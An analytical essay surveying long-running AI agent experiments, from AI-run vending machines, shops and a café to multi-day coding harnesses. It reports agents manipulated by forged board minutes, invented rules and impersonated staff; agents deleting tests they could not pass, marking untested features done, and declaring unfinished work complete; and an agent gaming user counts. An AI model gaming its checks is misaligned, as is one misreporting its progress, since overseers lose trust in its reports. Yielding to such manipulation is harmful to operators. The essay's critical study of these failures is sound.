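It's impossible to say how much of this came from better models. Anthropic changed the set-up throughout, and there is no clean boundary between the two phases. The customers changed too, because employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic gives a lot of credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. That is plausible, because the model doesn't have to remember a lesson from last month if a procedure reminds it what to check. But a newer model may also follow procedures more reliably. Separating the effects of the model and the tools would require running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, for similar customers.

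Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, probably did not help much. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Seymour. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was badly placed to notice when a conversation was no longer about the business. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the nightly chats.

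### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In mid-November 2025, reporters at the Wall Street Journal got a machine of their own for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who looked after it, described the trial in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version of the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a handful of people could write to it, before Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

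One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another invented a company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

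After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It refused special requests for a while. Then the reporter who had written the 140 messages produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. These stated that the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed this with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

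Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up, which makes it easier to lose track of goals and rules. This fits the free-for-all that came after 140 messages. It explains the invented rule and the forged minutes less well, because they might well have fooled the same model with an almost empty window. The number of people pressing Claudius also jumped at about the time its history was growing, so that could be another cause. Showing the forged papers to a fresh copy of the agents would have been an easy way to test whether a full window made them easier to fool.

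The second version was similar to the set-up that was doing well at Anthropic by then, but within two weeks it was giving its stock away. So some of the improvement at Anthropic probably depended on customers no longer trying so hard to exploit the shop. Stern's colleagues were also much more hostile than ordinary customers, since Anthropic had invited them to attack the system and 70 of them were competing to bankrupt it.

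### Seven machines and one happy hour

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents based on six models had served more than 500 people and sold just over $14,000 worth of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025).

Many models' language became more grandiose the longer they exchanged messages with themselves and with other agents, and this is the finding most closely tied to running time. In one case, Andon Labs staff, who handled refunds by hand, did not respond to refund requests for more than half an hour. The chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, described the delay as a nuclear apocalypse for its empire and wrote a large number of useless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs found that in extreme cases a strong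 sense of urgency led agents to stop using their tools efficiently. This looks a lot like the self-conditioning in Sinha's experiments, except that the agents were repeating a style rather than building on wrong sums. However, Andon Labs gives only examples and an impression that the grandiosity grew over time, and reports no measurements.

The agents also gave customers wrong information about their orders, sometimes because the facts no longer fit in the context window and sometimes because the agent failed to check them with a tool. Most agents apologized and corrected themselves when someone pointed out the mistake.

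A reminder could fix much larger mistakes. One agent, also running on Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and agreed to sell one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. When somebody asked whether the happy hour made financial sense, the agent calculated that it had taken on about $493,000 in costs against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

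It could evidently do the calculation, but did not do it while customers were praising its generosity. Andon Labs says that reminding agents of their profit goal and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible generally helped keep them on track. But asking whether an offer is viable also hints that it isn't. The agents already received an automatic daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, so a general reminder was apparently not enough.

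### A shop with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired people, but SFist (2026) reports that it failed to schedule any staff for opening day. In an early interview with Good Morning America, the founders said that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, and that rent was around $7,500 a month. Backlund, one of the founders, said that Luna could do each task individually but that something more strategic might be missing.

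The clearest memory failure took months to emerge. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna only issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it in August to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit.

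The policy had been in storage the whole time but nothing prompted Luna to look it up, so more storage would not have helped. Luna might have acted sooner if its harness had brought up the attendance rules whenever someone clocked in late. Still, it kept issuing warnings about the lateness, and a manager can recognize a problem like this without a written policy. Some of the delay probably came from the same tendency to please people that led Claudius to hand out discounts. Petersson said a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

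By then the shop had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed local news site SFGATE's description of a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy.

### A café in Stockholm

Mona, another Andon Labs agent, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026, at first on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It works in 30-minute cycles and instructs its baristas over Slack. It did well at setting up the business, arranging electricity and internet, advertising jobs and getting a permit for outdoor seating. But Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within a month it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in only $5,700. Its purchases included 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others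 it ordered so late that the café had no sandwiches.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window. She said that once an old order dropped out of it, Mona completely forgot what it had bought. That could explain why Mona kept ordering things that were already on the shelf, but an agent with a perfect memory of its past orders could still have made three of the strangest purchases. According to Business Today (2026), 3,000 gloves came in a single delivery. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of 120 eggs that Mona ordered in the first week of stocking a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

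Failures to follow up look more like lost coherence. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona accepted a booking for a 150-person event and failed to tell the staff. Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, though the driver had no key or door code.

After a few months, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a talk about a month later, Petersson said that the café had lost 6,000 under Gemini, without naming the currency, and that GPT seemed to be doing better. Gemini had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, while GPT was much harder to manipulate. But he warned that the comparison was messy, because Gemini had run the café when newspapers were writing about it. GPT also made mistakes. When asked to justify the opening hours, it analyzed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because it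 had never sold anything outside them, even though the café had always been closed at those times.

The café's revenue suggests that publicity mattered more than either model. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café earned 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café earned. A café with so few customers would struggle even if its manager had an excellent memory, though the missing sandwiches probably also discouraged people from returning.

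### Radio stations and replayed moments

Andon Labs also gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each a radio station, $20 and the same instructions. Over six months the stations developed entirely different personalities, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. The agents chose the music, ran the finances and had to find sponsors. Petersson said that whenever money came in, they spent it at once, for example on new songs. One station sold an advertising slot for $250, but he saw no sign of any agent saving or investing for the long term. Spending this way is poor business, but an agent that does it consistently for months hasn't drifted.

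A listener asked the Gemini station for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and the station played it. Andon Labs then copied the station's environment and history from that moment and replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

All the models received the same history, so the replays show differences between models rather than the effect of a long run. Replaying the request with most of the history removed would test the effect of a long run, but Petersson didn't report doing this. The same test would suit most of the cases above, including the forged board minutes and Luna's late worker.

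### A day running an app business

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a shorter, 24-hour run in which the agent worked almost without a break. Bottleneck Labs named the agent Saul and gave it a Mac mini, $350, an iPhone app called GutCheck with 61 users, and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. Saul made 1,129 tool calls and read 320.7 million tokens, about 284,000 per call, presumably because the harness sent it a long history each time.

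The app gained five users and no new revenue. Saul's balance fell by $99.50, exactly the price of a campaign it set up on a user-testing service. The headline gives the loss as $447, a figure that can't be derived from the balances.

Saul sensibly began by checking its cash, users, revenue and the state of the app. It found things to improve in the code, but decided its time was better spent finding customers. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It emailed Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to ask whether it could mention the app on the group's forum, and he agreed a few hours later. When an anti-bot check then blocked Saul from the forum, it asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he agreed to that too. To do this, Saul had to keep track of its goal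 and of what Roberts had already agreed to.

Saul's behaviour got worse as the deadline approached. The campaign it bought was for 50 testers, with an incentive to pay for the app, so it was in effect paying people to become customers. It sent the app's existing test users a lot of emails. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. It also never noticed that Chrome had used up the computer's memory, which froze the run for three hours.

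Saul mainly failed at finding customers. The blocked channels are enough to explain why it earned nothing, and a person might not have sold any subscriptions to such a small app in one day either, though Bottleneck Labs had no human comparison. The late tricks look like drift, because Saul went from trying to grow a business to trying to raise a user count. But in a 24-hour run, the deadline gets closer at the same rate as the history gets longer, so either could have caused the change. A 48-hour run would help to separate the two, because price changes that began after about 12 hours again would suggest the longer history was the cause, while a start after about 36 hours would suggest the deadline.

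### How much people helped

| Operation | Elapsed time | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Restocked the shop, acted as wholesaler, challenged false claims |
| Project Vend, second phase | Months | Stocked shelves, made deliveries, checked purchases, got agents out of bad deals |
| Newsroom trial | Three weeks | Received, stocked and logged all goods; replaced the agent after a week |
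| Seven vending machines | Months | Restocked, approved purchases, reminded agents of their goal |
| San Francisco shop | Since April 2026 | Staffed the shop, answered the agent's questions, prompted and carried out the dismissal |
| Stockholm café | Since April 2026 | Made and served everything, looked after the till and technical problems, replaced the model |
| App business | 24 hours | Set up the app, computer and accounts beforehand; an outsider agreed to post for the agent |

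Human help with physical work does little to weaken these results as evidence of coherence, because an agent that needs someone to fill a fridge may still keep perfect track of what is in it.

Having a human approve purchases makes a bigger difference, because it keeps the agent's mistakes from doing damage. At one of the vending machines, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human had to make the final purchase, and the business carried on. A shop's survival for several months is therefore weaker evidence of its agent's ability than it seems.

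Corrections matter most for the question of how long an agent can keep going. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of Luna, the San Francisco shop's agent, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. This may well be accurate, but Luna hadn't recognized that it was stuck on the attendance problem, which had gone on for months when a single question from Andon Labs resolved it.

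Suppose an agent runs a café for 200 days, and about every ten days a person fixes a serious mistake that the agent would not have noticed. This is evidence that the agent can manage about ten days at a time, repeated twenty times. To calculate how long Mona or Luna can manage between such corrections, we would need Andon Labs to publish a log of every message in which a person changed the agent's course.

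## Coding sessions of a day or more by a single agent

A coding agent doesn't need people to do physical work for it, and compilers and tests expose many of its mistakes as it works. AI companies began advertising runs of a day or more in autumn 2025. Claude Opus 4 had run for seven hours that May. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from September 2025, reports more than 30 hours of sustained focus on complex tasks but doesn't describe any of them. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reported that the model had built an entire application in 30 hours with minimal oversight. According to Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which relays a report from The Verge, this was a workplace chat application of about 11,000 lines, and the agent stopped when it had completed the task.

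Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported that the company's new coding model had worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI said the model would keep fixing test failures until it delivered a successful result, but did not say what it had built or how often it succeeded.

The agent could have written the chat application's 11,000 lines in about 37 minutes of the 30 hours, assuming ten tokens per line and 50 tokens per second. It presumably spent the rest of the time reasoning, reading files, running tests, rewriting code and waiting. Without a breakdown of that time, it's unclear whether the agent was testing carefully or redoing a lot of its work.

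### Better-documented runs from 2026

OpenAI's training slides, *Codex 301 Advanced Features and Automations*, report that GPT-5.2-Codex used 13 million tokens and produced 45,000 lines of code in a 25-hour run. Vaughan (2026), in *The ExecPlan Pattern*, adds that the agent built a complete design tool from an empty repository. It worked from files that held the requirements, a plan with milestones and a validation step, instructions for carrying out the plan, and a status log that it kept updated. OpenAI's figures for tokens, hours and lines of code don't show how well the tool works.

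Saul, the agent that ran an app business for 24 hours, read 320.7 million tokens, about 25 times as many in nearly the same elapsed time. Some of this difference may come from how the two companies counted text that the model reread, but elapsed time is still a poor measure of how much an agent has processed.

Cursor's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* lists three runs by early testers of a coding tool. One agent built a chat platform in 36 hours, another turned a web app into a mobile app in 30, and a third reworked a system for logins and permissions in 25. These weren't strictly single-agent runs, since Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes several agents checking each other's work against the plan. It also reports that long-running agents produced much larger sets of changes than other agents, and that developers merged them at comparable rates. A merge usually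 means somebody accepted the code, so the merge rate is better evidence than the durations, although reviewers may miss more faults in a larger change.

In the run with the strongest outside check, Claude Opus 4.6 took a few days to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang (Mishra-Sharma, 2026, *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*). Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher from outside this field, wanted a version that could also calculate how its predictions change when its inputs change, which makes fitting a theory to data much faster. He used mainly one agent working in sequence instead of dividing the job among many, because every stage of such a program depends on the ones before it and a small early error can shift everything later.

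The agent could compare its output with CLASS, an established solver. Mishra-Sharma set a target of agreement within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS agrees with the other standard program. The agent got within 1% on various outputs, but it didn't reach acceptable accuracy under all conditions, and he doesn't consider the result ready for real use.

The agent also made basic mistakes. For a while it tested the program with only one set of cosmological inputs, so it could miss any bug that appeared with others. It spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. Still, it kept getting closer to the target over several days, as measured by comparison with CLASS and not just by the agent's own judgment. Mishra-Sharma followed its progress on his phone and could have redirected it at any time, but doesn't say how often he did. The plan drew on an initial attempt at writing the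 solver, so the agent had some earlier mistakes to learn from.

### Why a duration proves little

A company that announces its longest run is choosing the best from an unknown number of attempts. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure and half of its runs fail within five hours. One run in 64 would last 30 hours, and 100 attempts would have a 79% chance of including at least one such run. Nobody seems to have published the number of attempts for any of the day-long runs above, or how much time the agent spent waiting for tools.

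The harness can also keep an agent going after it would have stopped. Mishra-Sharma found that agents sometimes made excuses to stop partway through a long job, such as that it was late and they could continue tomorrow. To counter this, he used a "Ralph loop". When an agent says it has finished, the harness sends it back to work with a prompt asking whether it is really done, up to 20 times in his example. This can get unfinished work completed, but it also makes the running time depend partly on a limit the user set.

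A user on OpenAI's forum describes leaving GPT-5.5 to work for almost 24 hours on a program of about 1.4 million lines (*Is this a world record?*). Afterwards the agent estimated that it had completed 65% to 70% of the task. Partial progress seems to be common on long jobs. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and the Completion Cliff* that 64% of runs on a benchmark of long command-line tasks made real progress, but only 4% finished.

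A run may also end with a program that looks finished but isn't. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues that this explains many people's claims that their agents work unattended for days. He checked some of these claims with mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. He concluded that the code usually had a high chance of being broken without its owners knowing. However, he is openly skeptical of long autonomous runs and may have looked harder for faults than for successes.

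### One feature per session

In November 2025, Anthropic published its first design for letting one agent work past the limit of its context window, in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. Each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and agents handled this badly. ericfode summarizes the failures in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. Others started in a later session, saw that a lot already worked, and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them the way a user would.

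Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours*, a talk by two Anthropic engineers, explain the procedure that Anthropic adopted. In the first session, an agent turns the user's request into a list of features, with a way to test each one. For one web application the list had more than 200 features, according to ZenML, and all of them started out marked as failing. The agent also creates a file for progress notes, a script that starts the application, and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code. In each later session, a coding agent does the following:

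1. It reads the progress notes.
2. It starts the application with the script and checks that the basics still work.
3. It picks one feature that is still marked as failing.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a web browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the new version of the code and marks the feature as passing.

The harness then starts another session with an empty context window, and repeats this until every feature passes.

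Working on one feature at a time makes the agent less likely to run out of context partway through a feature. The list makes it harder for the agent to decide too early that the work is finished, since an agent that sees 140 features marked as passing can also see 60 that aren't. With the check at the start, the agent can find out whether the last session broke something before adding more code. If a change goes badly wrong, the agent can return to an earlier version.

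The tests describe what a user should be able to do. In a chat application, for example, the agent might have to send a message, check that it appears, then reload the page to check that it was saved.

An agent can also pass a test by weakening it. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) quotes an instruction in Anthropic's harness that forbids agents to remove or edit tests, because they often deleted the ones they couldn't pass. Anthropic also stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. An agent could still alter the tests despite both measures.

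Wilson said that a detailed list could also commit every later session to the first session's design mistakes, because the first session could write down hundreds of features. Mishra-Sharma's agent had more freedom because it could edit its own plan. It also recorded which approaches had failed and why, so that later sessions wouldn't try them again.

### A separate evaluator

Agents in this harness still tended to go off track on complex jobs, and they were poor judges of their own work. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes agents confidently praising work that a person would find mediocre. Rajasekaran responded by dividing the job among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a single generator wrote the application, and an evaluator used the running application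 as a customer would and sent back a list of faults.

The planner described what the product should do and left out most technical details, since a technical mistake in the plan could spread through everything built from it. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator could object. They exchanged files until they agreed. For one level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.

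Rajasekaran tested the arrangement by asking Claude Opus 4.5, both alone and in the new harness, to write a program for making simple video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness's program made playable games, although one had a wall too high to jump over.

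The single agent stopped after 20 minutes, so it can't have failed because it ran for too long. It probably stopped too early and didn't check whether the central feature worked. The harness also had more than 20 times as much money to spend. A single agent with $200 and instructions to keep testing might have closed much of the gap, so the result doesn't show how much the separate evaluator contributed.

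The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. Early versions found real bugs but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a generator critical of its own work. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's records, looked for places where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its instructions to match. After several rounds its grading was reasonable, though it still missed bugs in features it hadn't explored.

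### Compaction and context resets

Anthropic's first harness reset the context between sessions, instead of compacting it into a summary, because of a problem Anthropic calls context anxiety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, even when a lot was left to do.

Compaction didn't fix this well enough. Resets did, but they made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and slowed each run, partly because the agent had to work out the state of the project at the start of every new session. They also depended on good notes, since the agent had no access to anything from the previous session that wasn't saved in its files.

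Anthropic's 30-hour claim was also about Sonnet 4.5, so the same model stopped too soon in some settings and kept going for more than a day in at least one other. Anthropic didn't say which harness it used for the 30-hour run, so resets may well be part of the explanation.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction and describes it as its first model trained to work across several context windows. The coding tool compacts the history automatically, as many times as the task requires. The new model scored 79.9% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, compared with 66.3% for its predecessor. But OpenAI also ran the new model at a higher reasoning setting, so we can't tell from the scores how much the compaction training helped.

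A summary may leave out something that the agent needs later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a complete log of the run outside the context window. The agent can recover missing details by rereading any part of the log, such as the steps just before a certain action. If the harness crashes, a new copy can resume from the last recorded event.

Models may not retrieve text removed from their context even when they can. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) varied one part of a simple harness at a time, with four models and 176 combinations of settings. When the harness removed old text but let the models retrieve it, they rarely did so and were no more accurate. The most efficient method was to delete old material by fixed rules first, and have a model summarize only after that. Managing context helped mostly by preventing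 runs from failing when the context window overflowed, and otherwise made little difference to how the agents behaved.

Wang's results are good evidence about sessions of ordinary length, but most of the tasks, which came from SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, are far shorter than a day's work. A log could still be valuable in a run of several days. An agent may have little reason to look back after compacting its history once, but after 30 compactions it may have forgotten why it designed something the way it did.

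### What newer models made unnecessary

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Reset between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| Work | One feature per session | One feature at a time | One continuous build |
| Testing | By the coding agent | By an evaluator after each stage | By an evaluator after the build |

Context anxiety was gone when Anthropic ran the older harness with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic called the resets "dead weight". In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson date this change to the next model, Opus 4.6. The written reports are more likely to be right, because two of them agree and one describes running the same harness with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

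Opus 4.6 also made it unnecessary to divide the work into single features. Rajasekaran first simplified the harness drastically, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which removal had caused this. He then removed one part at a time. Without the planner, the generator attempted less and built a simpler application. Without the division into features, the generator could still work coherently for more than two hours.

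Rajasekaran used the simpler harness to build a browser-based music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator, which now ran only after the build, still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything. He concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Even a better model would presumably still need one for harder tasks.

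Even after context anxiety ended, models didn't always finish their work. Mishra-Sharma still recommended the Ralph loop when he was using Opus 4.6. Prabaker and Wilson also warned that summaries can drift when a session repeatedly compacts its history, so they kept written criteria and files that all the agents could read.

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that this is a general pattern in which models learn to do what the harness used to do, and engineers then delete that part of the harness. Similarly, Wang found that planning made weaker models more accurate but mainly reduced the cost for stronger ones. The harness still matters for current models, though it's hard to say how much. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, cites a test in which the same model completed 68% to 88% of 25 tasks, depending on which of eight harnesses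 it used. He treats this as about the only proper measurement in the field, but the gap between the best and worst harness is five tasks, and eight equally good harnesses could differ by that much by chance.

### How long agents run in ordinary use

Coding agents usually work for a few minutes at most before a person steps in. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to measure how long agents worked between human inputs. The median was one minute. Only 5% of these stretches lasted more than 8 minutes, 1% more than 27 minutes, and 0.1% more than 94 minutes. A 30-hour run is about 19 times as long as that 94-minute threshold.

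The data end in late April 2026, and newer models have probably raised these numbers. When Opus 4.7 came out, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 150 minutes. That cutoff then settled at around 90 minutes, close to its level with Opus 4.6. Jellyfish thinks users test what a new model can do and gradually learn how long to trust it. The short stretches are therefore weak evidence about how long agents could have kept going. Many requests also need only a minute of work, and many people want to see the result before asking for more.

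Jellyfish reports that stretches of agent work in the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many saved code changes as those in the shortest 90%, and concludes that long-running agents are more productive. But the longest stretches lasted at least 94 minutes, while half of all stretches lasted a minute or less, so the long ones probably produced fewer changes per minute. They may still save people time, since nobody has to watch them.

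Jellyfish looked closely at a few of the longest stretches and found that some contained very little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated system to build and test some code. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

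## Projects of one to several weeks: a browser, a compiler and a proof

A project lasting weeks produces far more text than fits in a context window, so no agent can work with all of it at once. Three well-documented projects of this length also divided the work among many agents, most of which saw only a small part of it.

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
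|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | About a week | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Agents at once | Up to about 2,000 | 16 | Dozens |
| Lines of code | Over 1 million | About 100,000 | About 13 million |

The goal and the state of the work had to carry over from one session to the next. This could have happened through the model, the files from earlier sessions, or a checker (a program that accepts or rejects finished work).

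### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, first asked a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to plan and build a browser engine, and told it to keep going whenever it stopped. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent wrote good code in small pieces, but soon lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when it was far from finished.

Lin then tried many agents of equal rank with one shared file, where each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Most agents were waiting, so twenty did about as much work as one to three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the whole browser, and the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts.

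The next two designs put one agent in charge. In the first, a planner wrote a plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This design was too rigid, since each round took as long as its slowest worker. In the second, the executor also did the planning, reviewing and merging, and decided when the job was done. The executor began to sleep at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many roles.

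In the design that worked, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no information about the rest of the system. When it finishes, it reports what it did, what it found and any concerns to the planner that set the task. Planners therefore get short reports instead of everything the workers read, which presumably helps them keep track of the goal.

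The longest run lasted about a week. Lin said that people could stop a run once it had started but couldn't steer it (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). But the whole research project took about three weeks, and Lin's team revised the instructions between runs. Lin gives a peak rate of about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, but the project had nearly 30,000 commits in total, so the average over a full week can't have been more than about 180 per hour.

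To limit drift, Cursor required agents to keep rewriting their notes instead of adding to them, and to compact their history when the context window was nearly full. Their instructions also reminded them of the goal and encouraged them to question their assumptions. Even so, Lin wrote in the January 2026 announcement, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision. The announcement describes a judge that ended each cycle, after which the next one started afresh, but the later article says that Cursor had removed the judge. Cursor didn't publish a comparison of runs with and without any of these measures, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

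Lin also found that GPT-5.2 stayed on task much better than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. But Lin thought the wording of the instructions mattered more than either the model or the harness.

### Did the browser work?

Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code didn't compile. Compiling it produced 34 errors, and none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Agents had merged changes while the project's automatic checks were failing, and Cursor had published neither build instructions nor a version known to work.

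Cursor had deliberately accepted some of this. When Lin required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole system, because many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin therefore allowed small errors, and says other agents soon fixed them and the error rate stayed low and steady. If the code nearly always contains a small error, nearly every commit will fail to compile. A hundred commits also covers only a short part of the project, about six minutes at the peak rate or half an hour at the average. The critic's finding is therefore good evidence that Cursor hadn't prepared a working version to publish, but weak evidence that the browser had never worked.

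The browser partly worked. Willison built it using instructions that Cursor added a few days later, and it displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. In a demonstration, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, which most modern sites rely on, was off because an agent had disabled the unfinished engine. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), a Cursor engineer said he wouldn't replace Chrome with the new browser.

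The million lines of code are a poor measure of what Cursor's agents achieved in a week. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes responded by building a basic browser in three days with a single coding agent and 20,000 lines of code. This suggests that a simple browser needs far less code than Cursor's agents wrote, but it isn't evidence about unattended work, because a person directed the agent.

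The agents building the browser kept working coherently mostly because of the project's files and the planners. They had copies of the official web standards and could see in the code what others had built. They checked their work more loosely, using error messages from the compiler for Rust, the programming language they used, and comparing screenshots of pages with reference images. In a later run, a major reorganization left the code heavily broken, but these checks were enough for the agents to get it working again within a few days.

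Cursor has also reported a longer project, in which agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code from one web framework to another. The result passed automatic checks but still needed careful review.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile Linux. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The average session cost about $10 and produced about 70,000 tokens. It lasted at most about 2.7 hours, which assumes that all 16 agents worked without a break.

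The agents had no planner and no way to message each other. They kept notes on their progress and, when stuck on a bug, on what they had already tried. Each session began with an empty context window, the same instructions and a fresh copy of the code. The agent read the notes and chose a task, usually the most obvious next problem. It claimed the task by adding a small text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing the work, the agent merged it with the other agents' changes and deleted the file.

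Locks worked here with about as many agents as in Cursor's failed trial, probably in part because each task had its own lock, so agents didn't have to queue for a single file. Git also enforced the rule that two agents couldn't claim the same task, so agents didn't have to remember it.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. A test run printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and saved the details in a file that agents could search. Agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

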